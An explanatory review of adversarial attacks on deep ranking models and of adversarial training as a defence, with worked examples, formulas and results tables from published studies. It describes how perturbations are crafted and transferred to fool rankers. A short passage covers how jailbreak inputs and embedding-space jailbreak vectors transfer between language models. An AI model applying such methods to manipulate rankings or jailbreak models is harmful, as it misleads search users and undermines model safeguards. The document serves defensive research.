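# Adversarial Examples That Transfer Between Deep Ranking Models, and Adversarial Training as a Defence

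## How deep ranking models work and what it means to attack one

A deep ranking model, or ranker, is a neural network that scores how well each item in a collection matches a query, so that a search system can list the best matches first. Rankers order web and product search results, find photographs similar to a given one, and match faces. The items they rank (images, products, documents) are called candidates.

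An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network give a wrong output. Against a ranker, such a change can move a seller's product up a results page or a competitor's product down. Attackers rarely have a copy of the ranker they want to fool, but an adversarial example crafted on one network sometimes works on another, a property known as transfer. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own network while they train it. Researchers first developed both ideas for classifiers, networks that give each input one label from a fixed set, and both need adjustment to apply to ranked lists.

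### From a query to an ordered list

Most image rankers use a network f to turn each input into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The query and all the candidates are embedded in the same space, and training pulls similar inputs together. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, write d(q, c) for the distance between the embeddings of query q and candidate c. The ranker sorts the candidates by this distance, nearest first. Some systems use the cosine of the angle between vectors instead. For vectors of length one, this gives the same order, since the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

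Text search engines use the same design in their first stage, where the ranker is called a dense retriever. It embeds the query and the document separately and compares the vectors. The document's vector does not depend on the query, so an operator can compute vectors for millions of documents in advance and run the network only once per search. Recent retrievers use a large language model as the network. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the embedding as coming from the model's last layer, often from its activations at the final token (a token is a word or part of a word).

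The drawback is that the network never processes the query and document together. A reranker, also called a cross-encoder, reads the two as one text and outputs a single relevance score. This captures finer relations between their words but requires a separate run of the network for every pair. The usual compromise, described in the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is a pipeline in which a dense retriever picks a short list from the whole collection and a reranker orders it. In *Adversarial Retriever-Ranker for dense text retrieval* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), adding a reranker to a basic retriever raised the share of questions with an answer in the first result from 48.3% to 60.6%. An attacker has to get a document past both stages, because the reranker only reads documents that the retriever has picked.

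Developers commonly train embedding rankers with the triplet loss. It takes a query q, a matching candidate p and a non-matching candidate n:

L(q, p, n) = [β + d(q, p) − d(q, n)]+

The brackets with the plus sign turn any negative value into zero, and β is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the non-match is at least β farther from the query than the match is. *FaceNet* (2015), a face recognition system, used this loss with squared distances to keep pictures of one person close together and pictures of other people at least a margin farther away. Text retrievers more often use a contrastive loss, which has the same aim but compares one matching document with many non-matching ones at once.

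A two-dimensional example shows what an attack does to these quantities. The query is at (0, 0), candidate A, the correct match, is at (0.6, 0), and candidate B, a wrong one, is at (0, 0.8). A is nearer and ranks first. With β = 0.2 the triplet loss is [0.2 + 0.6 − 0.8]+ = 0, so training makes no correction for this triplet. If B's seller then alters the product photograph so that its embedding moves to (0, 0.5), while A and the query stay in place, B ranks first and the loss rises to 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3.

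### Measuring the damage

Researchers report such changes with several measures, which do not all depend on the same part of the list. Recall@1 (R@1) is the share of queries whose first result is a correct match. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes more of the list into account. Each relevant result earns credit according to its relevance, divided by log₂(position + 1), and the total is divided by that of the best possible order. In the example, the only relevant candidate drops from first place to second, so its credit falls from 1 to 1/log₂ 3, about 0.63.

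| | Before the attack | After B's shift |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from query to A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Distance from query to B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| First result | A | B |
| Triplet loss (β = 0.2) | 0 | 0.3 |
| R@1 | 1 | 0 |
| nDCG | 1 | 0.63 |

R@1 and nDCG measure the ranker's overall quality, so they may not reflect an attack on a single item. For example, moving a product from 900th place to 11th does not change R@1, or nDCG if only the top ten count. Zhou and colleagues track a single candidate by its normalised rank, which is its position divided by the length of the list. The 200th of 10,000 candidates has a normalised rank of 2%, and a value near 0% means the candidate is near the top.

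Studies of text ranking usually report the attack success rate, which Liu and colleagues define as the percentage of target documents that an attack moves up for the chosen query. This is a lenient standard, since a move from 900th to 899th place counts as a success. A high success rate therefore means little without the average number of places gained or the share of documents that reach the top ten.

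### How an attacker finds the change

Unlike in the example, a real attacker can move B's embedding only by changing B's pixels or words, and must stay within a perturbation budget. For images, the budget, ε, usually limits the change to any one pixel value. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount in the same way, so text attacks limit the number of words they add or replace, or require the new text to stay close in meaning to the old. The budgets of image and text attacks are therefore not comparable.

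The attacker wants a better rank but can't use rank itself to decide which direction to change the pixels in within the budget, because rank is a whole number and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves it the same. Zhou and colleagues replaced rank with a sum of triplet-like terms. To raise candidate c for query q, the attacker minimises the sum of [d(q, c) − d(q, x)]+ over all the other candidates x. In the two-candidate example, this sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for B before the attack and 0 after it.

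The standard tool for the minimisation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each round has two steps. The attacker first computes how the loss depends on each pixel and moves every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss. Then the attacker clips any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge:

c ← Clip(c − α · sign(∇L))

Zhou and colleagues call this a candidate attack when it alters the item in the collection and a query attack when it alters the query. Either can raise or lower the chosen candidates in the ranking. A query attack also changes the query's distance to every other item, so an attack on a picture of a lamp may bring shelves and toasters into the first results and reveal that the query was altered. To prevent this, they added a term to the loss that keeps the other top results roughly in place.

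Attacking a ranker therefore differs from attacking a classifier, which judges each image alone and has a correct label that the attacker can push the output away from. A ranker has no class label to attack, and whether a change succeeds depends on the other candidates. If a third candidate had been at distance 0.4 from the query, B's shift to 0.5 would have earned it only second place. Success also depends on the number of queries. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Zhou and colleagues took candidates with an average normalised rank of 50% and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidates rose to an average of 12.7% when each had to rise for one query, but only to 30.0% when the same altered image had to rise for ten.

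An attack can be described as shifting points only for embedding rankers. A reranker scores the query and document together, without computing a separate vector for the document, so an attacker has to raise the score of that pair.

### White boxes and two kinds of black box

PGD needs gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute the gradients directly. The main reason for studying this generous assumption, according to the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), is that it tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the target's internals.

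An attacker can attack a black-box model by transfer or by querying. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, a model of their own, and submits the result to the target without interacting with the target beforehand. In a query attack, the attacker submits many variants to the target and uses its outputs to guide the next attempt. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) divides query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the target's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks, which use only its final label.

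Work on text rankers often blurs the line between attacks that rely on transfer and attacks that rely on querying the target. The attack that Liu and colleagues describe as "transfer-based" queries the target repeatedly, then trains a surrogate to imitate its rankings. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) work in what they call a black-box setting, using a target ranker's responses to train a language model that writes promotional sentences. Once trained, the language model needs no further queries. Li and colleagues give the attacker no access to the target, no view of its document collection and no knowledge of what users will ask. All three are black-box attacks by the usual definition, but only a setting like Li and colleagues' isolates transfer. Success in the other two may depend heavily on what the attacker learned by querying.

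The distinction matters for defence because the same change in training can affect robustness to the two routes in opposite ways. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) varied the training settings of image classifiers and found that a lower learning rate (smaller steps when training adjusts the weights) improved robustness to transferred examples by up to 64%, while a higher one improved robustness to querying by up to 28%. The paper attributes this to a low learning rate producing a less smooth model. Such a model's gradients agree less with a surrogate's, but smaller changes are enough to fool it once an attacker can query it directly. The percentages may not hold for rankers, but testing a defence against only one route still gives little evidence about the other.

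### Adversarial training

The method that most later defences start from comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input with correct label y, S for the set of allowed perturbations, and E for the average over the data. The inner part is an attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss L largest. The outer part is training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

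In each training step, the developer draws a batch of labelled images and moves each to a random point within its budget. The developer then holds the network's weights fixed and runs PGD to change the images in ways that raise the network's loss. The sign in the PGD update is now plus, because the loss is the defender's. The developer then takes an ordinary training step on the weights, using the perturbed images with their original, correct labels. The next batch needs fresh perturbations because the network has changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 255-point scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. Each update takes seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

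If PGD solved the inner problem exactly, a small enough loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation succeeds, but PGD only approximates the solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence, but not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD.

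Their CIFAR-10 results also show that accuracy under attack depends heavily on the attacker's access to the network. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a white-box attack of seven PGD steps and to 45.8% with twenty steps. When the seven-step examples came from a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. When they came from a copy trained on ordinary images, it was 86.0%, so testing with this attack alone would have made the network seem almost immune.

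For a ranker, the developer can replace the classification loss with the triplet loss. The inner attack then searches for changes like the shift of B from 0.8 to 0.5, and the training step adjusts the weights to move B back out. But the developer has to decide which of the three inputs to perturb and how strongly. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that adapting the method directly led to model collapse, in which the ranker maps nearly all inputs to the same point.

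In the retrieval literature, "adversarial training" also has an unrelated meaning. In *IRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017), one model selects documents that look relevant while a second learns to tell them from the truly relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues train a retriever and a reranker against each other in a similar way. These are also min-max problems, with formulas much like Mądry's, but the adversary chooses among genuine documents without altering them, and the purpose is better ranking on ordinary queries. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 23.96% in the precision of the top five results, but this figure doesn't measure whether the ranker would withstand an altered document.

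## Explanations of why adversarial examples transfer, 2013 to today

Separately trained networks have different weights, so it is not obvious why a change computed from one network's gradients should fool another. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations since 2013, but none accounts for all the evidence. Most of that evidence comes from classifiers, and its relevance to rankers is largely inferred.

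### Blind spots and linear behaviour

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three small networks, two on one half and one on the other. They searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make a given network misclassify it. Examples crafted on one network fooled a differently sized network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, but a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors about 2.5% of the time. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the two rates to 98% and 43%, while noise still caused errors less than 3% of the time. So changes just large enough to fool the network they were crafted on transfer poorly, and an attacker has to make larger ones.

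"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2013) concluded that neural networks have blind spots whose structure depends on the data, which describes the phenomenon more than it explains it. The paper suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, but it is hard to see why different networks would have the same pockets. It also calculated how much each layer could amplify a small change, and acknowledged that this did not explain transfer.

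*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the output changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels, with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, each pixel contributes only 0.005 on average, but together they change the output by about 3.9.

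Developers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, an attacker can fool it by changing the image far enough in roughly the right direction. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, so similar directions fool them.

To test this, they used a deep network to create adversarial examples and gave them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. This fell to 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near certain learned points and is much less linear. The hypothesis predicts this difference, although Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it does not explain every mistake the models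 share.

### Copying the target and attacking several models

An attacker can also train a surrogate to resemble the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can see only the target's labels. The attacker starts with a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, queries the target for their labels and trains a surrogate on them. The attacker then computes the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest around each image, adds new images shifted in that direction, and queries the target again. This uses the queries to learn the target's decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where its label changes.

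A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made using a substitute model, while those hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The substitute doesn't need to be the same type of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could each imitate every type of model it studied except decision trees.

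Here adversarial examples transfer because the attacker has trained the two models to have similar boundaries. This doesn't explain why models that nobody has trained to agree also share adversarial examples. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that an attacker who trains a surrogate on separate data relies partly on luck, whereas one who imitates the target can improve the odds with more effort.

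Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When any wrong label counted as success, examples crafted on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label (a targeted attack), the second network gave that label at most 4% of the time.

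Crafting each example on four networks at once raised the targeted success rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. These examples used larger changes, but attacks crafted on a single network reached only 5% with changes of that size. A plausible reason is that a change that works on four networks can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

Plots of the area around one photograph suggest why targeted attacks are harder. The boundaries of the correct label nearly coincided across the five networks, but farther from the photograph the networks gave different wrong labels. The plots show only a two-dimensional slice around a single image, so they illustrate the explanation but are weak evidence for it.

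Moving a product down a ranker's list resembles an untargeted attack, because many directions lead away from the query. Moving it up is more like a targeted attack, so promotion might transfer less well than demotion. The analogy is loose, however, because an attack on a ranker can partly succeed.

### Shared directions and shared features

If each network has many adversarial directions, two networks are more likely to have some in common. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many there are by looking for perpendicular directions that each raise the loss by at least a set amount. If k perpendicular directions each have a cosine of α with the gradient, kα² cannot exceed 1, so an attacker who needs only 15% of the gradient's full effect can have up to 44 such directions.

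On two fully connected MNIST networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, of which 25 also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, the figures were only 15 and 2, far less sharing than the headline result suggests.

They also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries were. In an adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 from an MNIST image, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The attacker could move an image by up to 5, more than enough to cross both. An early form of adversarial training widened the gap to 0.63, which was still too little to stop transfer.

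A single direction computed from the data alone can fool different models. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of threes and sevens along the difference between the average three and the average seven. This cut a fully connected network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

But vulnerable models don't always share adversarial examples. Another experiment added a pattern of two pixels whose product was positive in images of sevens and negative in images of threes. A quadratic model could learn this rule, but a linear model could not. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other. On the original images, more than 60% had transferred. Transfer therefore requires the two models to rely on similar patterns in the data.

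Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these patterns are useful for classification even though people can't see them. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation:

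E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn non-robust features whenever they help.

In their main experiment, they changed images very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned them to a different class. For example, a photograph of a dog would still look like a dog, but the network would label it a cat. They then put the altered photograph in a new training set with the label "cat". The whole set looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it achieved good accuracy on ordinary test images with correct labels. The small perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real cats. If two networks learn the same patterns from similar data, a perturbation that exploits those patterns will affect both.

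This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models, but Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher's adversarial examples that don't exploit such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether non-robust features are really useful, given that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from supervised classifiers. That objection matters for rankers, which often learn from matching pairs without class labels. A faint texture that tends to appear in both images of a matching pair could serve as a non-robust feature for a ranker, but the classifier experiments don't show that it does.

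### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, expressed the idea of a shared direction as a formula. Let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target's loss with respect to the input x. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss L_T changes almost linearly:

L_T(x + δ) − L_T(x) ≈ δ · g_T

The attacker cannot compute g_T. If the budget limits the total length of δ to ε, the best attack on the surrogate is a step of that length along the surrogate's gradient:

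δ = ε · g_S / ‖g_S‖

Substituting this into the first expression gives

change in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. With white-box access, the attacker would step along g_T itself and the cosine would be 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. A limit on each pixel leads to a slightly different formula, but agreement between the gradients matters in the same way.

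Demontis and colleagues worked with classifiers. To apply the formula to a ranker, replace the loss with the quantity the attacker wants to change, here the distance d(q, c) between a query and a candidate. The attacker now steps against the gradient to reduce the distance. Altering c doesn't move a rival x, so c overtakes x only if the reduction exceeds the rival's lead:

ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ > d(q, c) − d(q, x)

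Suppose ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 2 and the cosine is 0.3. The transferred change then brings the candidate 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3 closer to the query, compared with 1.0 for a white-box attack.

| Rival's lead | Transfer attack (0.3 closer) | White-box attack (1.0 closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Candidate overtakes | Candidate overtakes |
| 0.5 | Rival stays ahead | Candidate overtakes |
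| 1.1 | Rival stays ahead | Rival stays ahead |

We should therefore expect a transfer attack on a ranker to promote an item only partway. The number of places gained depends on how closely the candidates are packed. A shift of 0.3 might move a product past hundreds of candidates in the middle of a large collection but past none near the top, so an attack could raise almost every product without getting any onto the first page.

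The relevant gradient for a query attack is the gradient of the difference between the two distances. For a reranker, it is the gradient of the relevance score.

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on images of eights and nines, using separate training sets for surrogates and targets. They compared simpler and more complex versions of several learning methods, including small neural networks. Attacks kept more of their white-box effect when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. Attacks made on simpler surrogates generally transferred best, because these models have smoother loss surfaces that change less when the training data change. More complex targets were easier to fool because their gradients were larger. Tests on Android malware showed the same main patterns.

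Large networks fit the formula less closely. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the average cosines between their ImageNet networks' gradients were only 0.01 to 0.04, and described the gradients as almost perpendicular. Yet a single step along one network's gradient fooled the others 75% to 93% of the time, compared with 14% to 33% for random noise of about the same size.

Part of the answer may be that the attacks were much stronger than they needed to be to fool the network they were crafted on. A change of about 1.3 on the 255-point brightness scale was typically enough to do that, but the changes that transferred well averaged about 23, some 18 times as much. Low cosines also matter more than they appear to, because two unrelated directions in an image with 150,000 pixel values would typically have a cosine of around 0.003. The linear approximation is also unreliable for changes as large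 as the ones that transferred well.

The formula is therefore more accurate for small perturbations than for large ones. The cosine of 0.3 in the ranking example could also be too high. With a cosine of 0.03, the candidate would move only 0.03 closer to the query and would not overtake either of the nearer rivals.

### Changes to inputs and changes to representations

Models can agree on their outputs while having very different internal vectors. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) used this to explain a difference between text and image jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model comply with a harmful request. Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, but two earlier studies found that image jailbreaks seemingly did not transfer between models that process both images and text.

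In their mathematical example, a network computes an internal vector φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w to get the output w · φ(x). A second network has the same internal vectors, but rotated, and its weights are rotated to match. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any altered input harms both equally. But if an attacker adds a fixed vector directly to φ(x), chosen to do the most damage to the first network, the same vector generally doesn't line up with the second network's weights. For a random rotation in H dimensions, its effect on the second network is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help, and the average size of that effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first network, or about 3% with 768 dimensions.

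The same reasoning applies to the earlier two-dimensional ranker, with the query at (0, 0), A at (0.6, 0) and B at (0, 0.8). A second ranker that rotates everything by 90 degrees has A at (0, 0.6) and B at (−0.8, 0), so all distances from the query stay the same. If B's seller makes the same alteration as before, B moves to (0, 0.5) in the first ranker and (−0.5, 0) in the second, and comes first in both. But the alteration adds (0, −0.3) to B's embedding in the first ranker, and adding that same vector in the second gives (−0.8, −0.3), which is 0.85 from the query, farther than B's original 0.8.

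Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Changes to the input images worked almost as well on other networks as on the ones they were made for. Changes to internal layers mostly failed to transfer, with some exceptions at the first layer.

They then optimised vectors to insert into a language model in place of ordinary words. These vectors rarely worked on independently developed models, but transferred well among 13 versions of one model fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The cosine similarity between corresponding internal vectors was above 0.9 for these versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

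Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as the paper acknowledges. The image jailbreaks also pose a difficulty, because pixels are inputs too. Gupta and colleagues treat images as closer to internal changes because each model has a separately trained component that converts them into vectors for the language model. That may be right, and they did get attacks to transfer by optimising the vectors after this conversion, but it makes the line between inputs and representations less clear than in the mathematical example. For a model that ranks images and text together, it may not be obvious which side an altered image falls on.

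### Do rankers share a geometry?

The rotation example shows that attacks can transfer between two embedding rankers that use different coordinates. The distances between items must agree across the two rankers, including the distances to altered items. Several recent studies of text models address whether distances between unaltered items agree across models.

Different text embedding models place the same text in incompatible vector spaces. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that learns to translate embeddings from one model's space into another's without examples of the same text in both. This would be very difficult if the two spaces did not arrange texts in similar ways. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that different language models also arrange their vectors for individual tokens in similar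 ways, including which tokens are close together. Some of this similarity seemed to persist in later layers.

*From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) grouped text embedding models by the overall shape of their embedding spaces and found that similarity depended more on a model's family than on its size. A small model from the target's family might therefore be a better surrogate than a large model from another family.

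These studies examine the kind of models search engines use to rank documents, but they report similarities only between embeddings of ordinary text. Two models could give every ordinary document a similar position and still respond differently to one that an attacker has altered to exploit a weakness. Shared geometry makes transfer between rankers plausible, but measuring it requires attacks on rankers. The attack experiments behind the other explanations in this section used classifiers or generative language models, so applying those explanations to rankers is an extrapolation.

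*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer theory that may fit embedding models particularly well. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions (superposition), so the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, if three concepts share a plane at angles of 120 degrees, adding one unit of the second lowers the reading for the first by half a unit. An attacker can therefore suppress one concept by adding a little of several others.

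*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and an image classifier that superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition in artificial settings and showed that superposition was enough to create adversarial vulnerability. They attribute transfer to models trained on similar data packing their concepts together in similar ways. A dense retriever has to fit a document's whole content into one vector, so some interference between concepts seems likely there too.

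Recent work on classifiers also shows why a single surrogate is a poor test of a ranker. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer success depended strongly on the pairing of surrogate and target. A target that resists examples from one surrogate may therefore just be badly matched to it. Sharing a backbone (the main body of the network) mattered more for one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study did not measure gradients or internal representations, so its results don't identify the mechanism responsible.

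Adversarial training can produce a better surrogate for attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations crafted on adversarially trained image classifiers transferred more widely than those crafted on ordinary ones. Its explanation is that ordinary networks rely on small, localised details that differ between architectures, while adversarially trained networks rely more on meaningful parts of the image. This finding fits poorly with the view that transfer comes mainly from shared non-robust features, which adversarial training is supposed to discourage. It fits better with Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks crafted on smoother surrogates transfer well. If the same is true of rankers, a company that publishes an adversarially trained ranker could be giving attackers a better surrogate for attacking other companies' rankers.

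## 2018 to 2020: the first attacks on image rankers and how far they transferred

Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups attacked image rankers directly and tested some of their adversarial images on other networks. Some attacks aimed only to disrupt the search results. Others aimed to retrieve particular images or change the rank of one chosen item, so fewer outcomes counted as success. The attacks tested on other networks kept anywhere from almost none to more than four-fifths of their effect.

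### One perturbation for every query

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, looked for a single pattern of pixel changes, called a universal perturbation, that makes a search engine return irrelevant images when an attacker adds it to any query. The attacker computes the pattern once and can then reuse it on new images.

They first sorted a photo collection into clusters of similar embeddings. The simpler version of their attack uses the triplet loss with the roles reversed. If f′ is the embedding of the altered query, f_near that of an image from the query's own cluster and f_far that of an image from the farthest cluster, the attacker minimises

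[α + d(f_far, f′) − d(f_near, f′)]+

where α is a margin. This pulls the query towards images that look nothing like it. A stronger version tries to reverse the whole list, and gives each pair of results a weight according to how much swapping them would change nDCG.

Li and colleagues tested six rankers on photographs of landmarks in Oxford and Paris. The rankers combined three backbones (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101) with two methods of pooling, the step that condenses a backbone's output into one vector. With white-box access, the stronger attack removed 48% to 68% of a ranker's retrieval score. One of the scores was mean average precision (mAP), which is high when all the relevant images are near the top. On the best ranker, based on ResNet-101, mAP for the Oxford photographs fell from 86.2 to 31.7.

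A universal perturbation designed to fool a classifier cut that ranker's score by only 24%, compared with 68% for the ranking attack. This supports the view that rankers need their own attacks, although the difference was much smaller on VGG-16.

The perturbations transferred well between rankers with the same backbone and poorly between backbones:

| Crafted on | Score lost by AlexNet rankers | Score lost by VGG-16 rankers | Score lost by ResNet-101 rankers |
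|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35–57% | 11–14% | 8–12% |
| VGG-16 | 15–16% | 60–68% | 18–20% |
| ResNet-101 | 14–16% | 20–24% | 58–68% |

Each range covers both pooling methods. Between backbones, a transferred perturbation did only 12% to 35% of the damage that a white-box perturbation did to the same target. These conditions favoured the attacker, since all six rankers were trained on the same photographs. But the losses were larger than an arbitrary pattern would cause, since perturbations computed on networks with random weights removed only 5.5% of an AlexNet ranker's score and 1.7% of a VGG-16 ranker's.

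All six rankers began as ImageNet classifiers. Perturbations computed on a classifier with the target's architecture, before any training for retrieval, removed 33% of the score on AlexNet and 29% on VGG-16. An attacker who knows which classifier a company started from may therefore do better using that classifier than using a ranker with a different architecture.

Li and colleagues raised the losses to 40% and 45%, about 70% of the white-box figures, by training a copy to reproduce the target's ranked lists. This method requires the attacker to query the target and know its architecture. They also tried their perturbations on Google Images, where about 63% of the original results disappeared, but they report no comparison with random noise for that test.

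### A query in disguise

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, had almost the opposite aim, which was to let someone search with a private photograph without uploading it. The user alters an unrelated picture, such as one of a flower, until its embedding matches that of the private photograph, which might show a tower. The user then uploads the altered flower picture, and the search engine returns pictures of the tower.

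If h(x) is the embedding of the altered picture x, t the hidden photograph and c the original flower, the user minimises

L(x) = 1 − h(x) · h(t) + λ‖x − c‖²

Since the embeddings have length one, the first part is zero when they match exactly. The second part keeps the picture close to the original flower. In most experiments, Tolias and colleagues set λ to zero and relied on starting from the flower to keep the result looking like a flower. The optimisation could therefore change the pixels by any amount.

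A good attack of this kind should leave mAP almost unchanged, because the disguised query should find what the hidden photograph would have found. Disguises crafted and tested on AlexNet changed mAP by no more than 1.2 points on four collections. When disguises crafted on AlexNet and ResNet-18 together were tested on VGG-16, mAP on photographs of Paris fell from 54.0 with the hidden photograph to 6.6 with the disguise. On the other three collections, mAP fell to between 8% and 15% of its original value.

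Tolias and colleagues concluded that transfer to an unseen network is harder in retrieval than in classification. This resembles the finding by Liu, Chen and colleagues that targeted attacks on one classifier rarely produce the chosen label on another. Crafting examples on four networks helped a good deal in that study, so the two surrogates Tolias and colleagues used may have been too few. The disguised image also has to land close to one particular point in the target network's embedding space, which is harder than bringing a seller's product closer to the query than its rivals.

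Even with the same network, the attack was sensitive to how the search engine prepared its images. In one test on the Paris photographs, mAP fell by 20.7 points with a ResNet-18 ranker that shrank its inputs to 512 pixels. Adding a blur during the optimisation reduced the drop to 11.9 points. Not knowing the target's image size therefore makes the attack harder, even if the networks match.

### Mis-ranking pedestrians

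Person re-identification is the task of matching a photograph of a pedestrian with pictures of the same person from other cameras. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, trained a network, called a generator, to produce a perturbation for each photograph. Its main loss for a photograph x is, in simplified form,

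[max over other people o of d(x, o)² − min over pictures s of the same person of d(x, s)² + Δ]+

where Δ is a margin. Lowering this loss draws in even the farthest stranger and pushes away even the nearest correct match.

Wang and colleagues designed the attack to transfer. Building on the idea that adversarial examples exploit real features in the data, they reasoned that a generator that captured general features better would produce more transferable changes. They therefore trained the generator against a second network, which was trained to distinguish altered photographs from real ones at three scales.

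With a budget of 16 on the 255-point brightness scale, the white-box attack reduced the R@1 of AlignedReID, a strong re-identification system, from 91.8% to 1.4%. With a budget of 10, R@1 was still 24.4%. The mis-ranking loss alone reduced R@1 to 4.5%, compared with 13.7% for the paper's own version of a misclassification loss.

They then applied perturbations learned on AlignedReID to three other systems, all tested on the same collection of photographs, Market1501:

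| Target system | R@1, no attack | R@1, white-box attack | R@1, transferred attack | Share of the white-box drop that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | 88.6% | 5.0% | 31.7% | 68% |
| HACNN | 90.6% | 0.9% | 14.8% | 85% |
| LSRO | 89.9% | 0.9% | 17.0% | 82% |

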